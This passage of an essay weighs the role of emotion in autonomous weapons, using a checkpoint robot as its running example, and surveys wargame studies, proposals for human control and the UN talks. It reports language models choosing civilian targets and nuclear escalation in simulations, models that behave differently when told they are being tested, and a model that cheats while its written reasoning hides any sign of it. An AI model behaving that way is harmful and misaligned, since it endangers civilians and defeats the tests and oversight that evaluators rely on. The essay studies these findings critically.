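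An emotional tone can improve a model's performance. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) tested short expressions of happiness, surprise, fear, sadness, disgust or anger placed before ordinary tasks. Choosing a suitable emotion for each task gave more reliable gains than using no emotion. Soldiers calling for help, however, will not choose their tone to improve the software's performance.

### Models that choose targets

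*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 in 90 simulated crises set in three parts of the world. The models played opposing states and chose military actions over several turns. All three chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5.

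The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on. Drinkall scored each strike by the noncombatant casualties it would likely cause, and the average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the later ones. This may only mean that later turns offered the models more reasons for large attacks, though in soldiers such a change might suggest growing anger or numbness. Drinkall did not examine the models' internal states, so the experiment cannot show whether anything like desperation was also rising.

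Newer models have also been quick to escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in simulated crises. According to Peiris, the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the crises and never chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds that the models did sometimes reduce their violence under pressure, and that a threat was more likely to provoke the other side than to make it yield.

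*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) argues that acting without emotion may be a weakness in a crisis, because leaders often need to put themselves in their opponents' place and grasp non-material costs. Critics of autonomous weapons make a similar argument about soldiers' compassion. The wargames cannot confirm that a lack of emotion is a weakness, because nobody compared the models with otherwise identical ones that had more empathy. Peiris suggests that a model might also escalate because books about nuclear crises focus on escalation.

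Small changes that have nothing to do with emotion can alter these decisions too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) used one sentence to tell 20 models that they were taking an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as people want. All 20 became less willing to start a war, and for nine of them, the number of civilian victims replaced the chance of success as the most important factor.

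Most of this apparent increase in concern for civilians may not be real. The models gave lower ratings overall, which made every factor appear to matter less, and the apparent effect of benefits such as strategic gains shrank the most. After a correction for the lower ratings, it was unclear whether the models as a group had become more sensitive to civilian deaths. An army that tested a robot's software in a way that was obviously a test could therefore be misled about how it would behave in use.

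None of these wargames added anger, fear or grief to the instructions and then counted strikes on civilians. An experimenter could give half of the models in Drinkall's simulation a plain report that the enemy had killed 12 soldiers, and the other half the same report with a description of the survivors weeping and wanting revenge. If civilian strikes occurred in 30% of the plain runs and 50% of the emotional ones, about 90 runs of each would usually be enough to detect the difference. This test would be inexpensive and much more direct than asking a model whether it feels anxious.

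### Could such a weapon be free of emotion?

A weapon built on a language model would probably not feel emotion, although Sofroniew and colleagues take no position on whether a model could feel anything. If the model resembled Sonnet 4.5, it would be hard to say that it had no functional emotions. Even if Peiris is right that these states represent situations, they sometimes push the model towards doing what a desperate person might do.

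Arkin wrote that engineers can design robots without the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgement. That is true of his ethical governor, because people wrote all its rules and included none for revenge. The same reasoning does not apply to software that learned from the writing of millions of people, some of whom were terrified or wanted revenge. Further training can change the balance of emotional states in such software. In Sonnet 4.5, it made states such as "gloomy" and "brooding" more active and states such as "playful" and "spiteful" less active, but it did not remove them.

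The description may well fit other software, such as a small program trained only to recognise tanks or petrol stations in photographs. That training would not teach it what desperation makes people do. It would also be of little use at the checkpoint, where the robot has to judge what a driver intends. The models best able to judge this learned about people from human writing, which is probably also the source of their emotion-like states.

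Arkin's robot would also be easier to inspect. Its guilt is a single number that anyone can read, and a higher number always means fewer weapons. Finding the "desperate" vector in Sonnet 4.5 took a team of researchers with full access to the model's internal activity. That model could cheat without sounding desperate, so an army that could read only a robot's written reasoning might see no sign of desperation in its explanation for killing the driver.

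## What the evidence implies for design and rules

An army guarding the checkpoint could let a robot decide when to shoot, keep a person in charge of each shot, or set most of the rules for shooting before any car arrives. Which option is safest for drivers depends partly on whether emotion mostly distorts, informs or restrains judgement.

| Arrangement | What it assumes about emotion | Where it would fail among civilians |
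|---|---|---|
| A robot that follows fixed rules and works away from civilians | Nobody needs emotion to attack a warship or a radar | Civilians turn up anyway, such as a fishing crew or refugees crossing a field |
| A robot that reads emotion but has none | Recognising fear does not require feeling it | The driver's face is hard to see, or a bomber looks as frightened as she does |
| A robot with artificial moral emotion | A computed state such as guilt can restrain a machine | The restraint comes after the first deaths, or never if nobody reports them |
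| A person who approves each attack | Human judgement, and perhaps pity, improves the decision | The person is rushed, far away or too trusting of the machine |
| People who certify the weapon and the target beforehand | Emotion mostly distorts, so people should decide while calm | Someone behaves in a way that nobody foresaw or tested |
| No autonomous attacks on people | People's understanding and mercy are worth more than a machine's calm | Frightened and angry soldiers go on making mistakes |

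### Machines that decide alone

Keeping robots away from civilians avoids most of the dispute about emotion, because the robots then have few people to read. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, writes in Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* that a sea mine in a declared minefield needs much less ethical understanding than an autonomous weapon in a crowded city. But an army cannot keep a checkpoint robot away from civilians, because the checkpoint is there to deal with them.

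In 2014, a commission chaired by Omand concluded that nobody could program a ground weapon to comply with the Geneva Conventions. In a talk in June 2026, he said that advances in AI had changed his mind. He believes a sound human decision combines analysis with thinking that draws on memories, hopes, fears and values. In his scheme, the machine does the analysis, and commanders supply the values beforehand as numerical weights, for example on civilian harm. Investigators could later read the weights in a log, whereas they can rarely reconstruct a soldier's choice made in three seconds under fire.

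Commanders have to be explicit when they set weights, and the results can be alarming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bomber at the barrier would kill four people and that the robot counts every innocent life equally. It would then shoot whenever the chance that a driver is a bomber exceeded 20%. Just above that level, nearly four of every five drivers it killed would be innocent. The legal duty to treat people as civilians when in doubt seems to rule this out. The weights would therefore have to operate within fixed prohibitions like those in Arkin's ethical governor.

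A robot that reads emotion could be useful before it is good enough to decide alone. Software has done well on written descriptions of emotional situations but worse on video. Engineers could therefore program the robot to wait when someone looks frightened, but never to shoot because someone looks angry. A misreading would then usually delay the robot rather than kill a furious but harmless father. Bombers might learn to look frightened, so the robot would also need other evidence. Arkin's artificial guilt would also make a robot more cautious, but the emotion-like states in language models have effects that are too mixed for this job.

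### The value of a second look

In an invented example, five of the 1,000 people who approach a checkpoint are hostile. A detector correctly classifies 95% of the hostile people and 95% of the harmless ones, so on average it flags 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 attackers and 995 × 0.05 = 49.75 civilians. It catches nearly every attacker, but about ten of every eleven people it flags are harmless. A robot that fired at everyone the detector flagged would shoot about 50 civilians.

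Suppose the robot holds its fire and runs a second check on the people it has flagged. If this check is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the detector's, 4.75 × 0.95 ≈ 4.5 attackers and 49.75 × 0.05 ≈ 2.5 civilians remain flagged.

| Checks before firing | Attackers still flagged | Civilians still flagged | Chance that a flagged person is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.75 | 50 | 9% |
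| Two, with independent errors | 4.5 | 2.5 | 64% |
| Three, with independent errors | 4.3 | 0.1 | 97% |
| Two, with half their errors in common | 4.6 | 26 | 15% |
| Two, with identical errors | 4.75 | 50 | 9% |

In this example, an independent second check protects more civilians than removing fear does. In the Dutch experiment with the shoot-back cannon, fear raised wrongful shots by about 55%. If fear had the same effect on a guard who was otherwise as accurate as the detector, he would flag about 77 civilians instead of 50. Calming him would spare 27 people, and the second check would then spare another 47.

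A robot can often take that second look because a commander can accept losing it. It also has no inherent right of self-defence, as Arkin argued in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* (2020). In *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), a statement to the UN's expert group, the United States listed "reducing the need for immediate fires in self-defense" among the ways autonomy might protect civilians. A remote-controlled robot could wait just as long, so the ability to wait is not an argument for letting software choose the target.

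Waiting for a second check is also risky. Two checks miss about one attacker in ten, compared with one in twenty for a single check, and the delay gives a bomber time to get closer to the people queuing behind the barrier.

Most of the benefit disappears if the two checks make the same mistakes. Two programs trained on the same patrol videos may both mistake young men on motorbikes for attackers, and a dirty windscreen will obscure the view from both cameras. A different kind of evidence would help more, such as whether the car brakes, how the driver answers a question in her own language, or what an explosives sensor detects.

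A human guard could be a valuable second check even without compassion, because people and software probably make different mistakes. But if he sees the software's assessment first, he may adopt it. An army could reduce this risk by having him judge the driver before showing him the assessment.

### Control during an attack or certification before it

Many opponents of autonomous weapons want *meaningful human control*, which requires people to understand and influence each use of force enough to answer for it. According to Heller, most proposals follow three conditions set out by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. A person must know the target area well enough to notice changes, have time to think about the target, and be able to call off the attack quickly. But the term's meaning has shifted. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?*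 describes an early paper that used it almost as a test of which weapons to prohibit. One contributor later described it as "a set of processes and rules", not physical control.

Heller doubts that people can meet the three conditions in combat. Operators tend to trust computers too much, and the studies he cites found that neither expertise, nor teamwork, nor a warning that the computer might be wrong cures this. The more reliable the machine, the less carefully people check it. Operators can also trust a computer too little. The captain of the American destroyer John S. McCain distrusted its glitchy new navigation system, and Heller cites this as an explanation for the ship's collision with a tanker in 2017. Watching screens for hours wears people out, and they make mistakes when they must suddenly switch from watching to deciding. Faster weapons and swarms of drones would make all these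 problems worse.

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed an alternative called *meaningful human certification* in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). People would first certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. They would also have to establish that the weapon can identify the target and respond to unexpected events better than people could in similar circumstances. Heller supports the idea partly because he expects people who program and activate weapons to feel less stress and anger than soldiers or supervisors, since they are away from the battlefield and do not have to decide in the moment.

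Two cases from Cummings test this reasoning. In April 1994, American fighter pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two American helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. In May 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The planners had the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps. The pilots had to identify a possible threat quickly, but planners usually have days or weeks to prepare an attack on a building. Time and distance from danger did not prevent the planners' mistake, and a more accurate weapon would still have hit the wrong building. Cummings accepts that people make mistakes in planning but thinks it is at least clear who is accountable.

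Certification works best for fixed targets such as a warehouse or a bridge, which planners can check before launch. Cummings wrote in 2019 that missiles already hit such targets better than pilots did, but that machine vision was too unreliable for moving targets and would remain so in the near future. Machine vision has since improved, but automatic target recognition remains unreliable.

People cannot certify a particular driver as hostile before the driver arrives, so they would have to certify a type of behaviour as hostile and then test whether the robot recognised it. Suppose soldiers wrongly shoot five of every 1,000 innocent drivers who fail to stop. Testers would have to run about 600 realistic trials with such drivers without one wrongful shot to be 95% confident that the robot did better. That result would hold only for conditions like those in the trials.

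A person's status can also change after certification. In Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, points out that a fighter may surrender or be wounded between the weapon's activation and its attack. The weapon would have to detect this by itself.

Heller's expectation of calm is also too general. The superiors in Gaza shouted for more targets even though nobody in the office was under fire.

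### Does a supervisor bring compassion?

Wilson argues that decisions in war ought to be difficult, and that meaningful human control and human emotions are closely linked. This is a good reason to want human control only if the person in control has time to find the decision difficult. The officer who spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets did not have that time. Cummings considers control hardly meaningful when the person who releases the weapon is 4,000 miles away.

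The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) collects submissions from governments and other organisations. In it, the State of Palestine uses the term "nominal human input" for this kind of approval, in which a person clicks without further moral or legal reflection. It wants the law to treat a weapon as autonomous even if it requires such a click. The ICRC would likewise disregard human inputs that do not materially affect how the weapon selects or attacks a target.

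Distance alone does not rule out compassion. Someone steering a single robot at the checkpoint, with a clear picture and no fear of dying, might feel more for the driver than a terrified guard would. The Russian operators in Kherson also had a clear picture, but they were carrying out a policy of attacking civilians. Compassion therefore needs time, a good view and a commander who lets operators refuse. A person supervising 40 robots would lack the time, but might still catch an obvious error.

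These differences matter for rules that distinguish between people *in the loop*, who take each decision to attack, and people *on the loop*, who watch a weapon and can stop it. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) argues for prohibiting weapons that no person supervises, but says that some with a person on the loop may be acceptable under restrictive conditions. At the checkpoint, a person on the loop would have at most the seven seconds the guard has now, unless the robot waited.

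### What governments say about emotion

Governments cite emotion in arguments both for and against military robots. The United Nations report records the objection that machines lack empathy and compassion. Its list of possible benefits includes avoiding errors caused by an operator's "mental or physical state".

Russia says that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm that comes from operators' mistakes, their mental or physical state and their "moral, religious or ethical beliefs". The shooting experiments give some support to the point about mental state, but removing stress would not have prevented the attacks in Kherson. Moral beliefs can also lead a soldier to refuse a criminal order.

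Serbia, by contrast, calls empathy "perhaps the most important feature" in deciding how to use weapons, and argues that machines can't weigh the consequences of an attack. Its submission mentions that Serbia was attacked in 1999 with somewhat older systems, but gives no evidence that soldiers' empathy protects civilians more than their anger endangers them.

Other governments argue mostly about judgement and control:

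| Government | Position in 2024 |
|---|---|
| United States | Avoids the term "meaningful human control" and wants "appropriate levels of human judgment", which vary with the situation. Expects computers to perform some functions better than people |
| Israel | Says that international law does not require human control over weapons and that control is not an end in itself |
| United Kingdom | Wants meaningful human control, but would let the type and timing of human involvement depend on the context |
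| Italy | Would regulate a weapon instead of banning it if a person keeps the final decision to use force |
| Ireland | Says that decisions to use force require value-based human judgement, and warns that software may mistake civilian men for combatants |

Small differences in the wording of rules can matter. In September 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the UN's expert group to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control" in its draft. Otherwise a government might argue that a machine's own judgement was enough.

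The ICRC's proposal would settle the checkpoint case most clearly. It would ban any autonomous weapon that a person's presence can trigger, or whose target description represents people. One reason is that a general description is unlikely to cover all the signs that somebody is wounded, surrendering or otherwise protected, though better software could reduce this problem. The ICRC also thinks that killing by a machine process undermines the user's agency and the victim's dignity, an ethical objection that better software could not weaken.

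Other autonomous weapons could attack only things that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, and their users would have to keep them away from concentrations of civilians. Because a family car is not such an objective, an army could not evade the ban by ordering its robot to shoot at cars instead of drivers.

Such a ban would give up any advantage that a machine without emotions might eventually have in choosing whom to shoot. It would still allow remote-controlled robots, whose weak point is the radio link. If a robot held fire whenever it lost contact, an enemy could jam it just before sending in a car bomb, so the army would still need concrete blocks or soldiers behind it.

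Arkin supports a moratorium on autonomous weapons, and wrote in 2020 that a ban should follow if they cannot reduce harm to civilians. Even he sees some value in human horror, since he wanted robots to work alongside soldiers, not replace them, so that people would not forget how horrible war is.

### The decision in Geneva

On 21 November 2026 the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Government experts will draft it and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The experts already have a draft set of elements, which the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to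 the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised for reflecting areas where governments' views had converged.

Many governments had wanted more. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had called for negotiations. Brazil and six other countries proposed opening them in Geneva, but a single country can block an agreement because the convention works by consensus, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* explains. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) names Israel as another main opponent. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity.

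The conference's president expects the talks to clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the law of war and which they can only regulate. A text based on the ICRC's proposal would prohibit a checkpoint robot from choosing whom to shoot, however well it read faces or computed guilt. A text based on the American position might let the robot choose if its users exercised appropriate judgement. For now, armies have only the existing law of war and their own policies to guide them.
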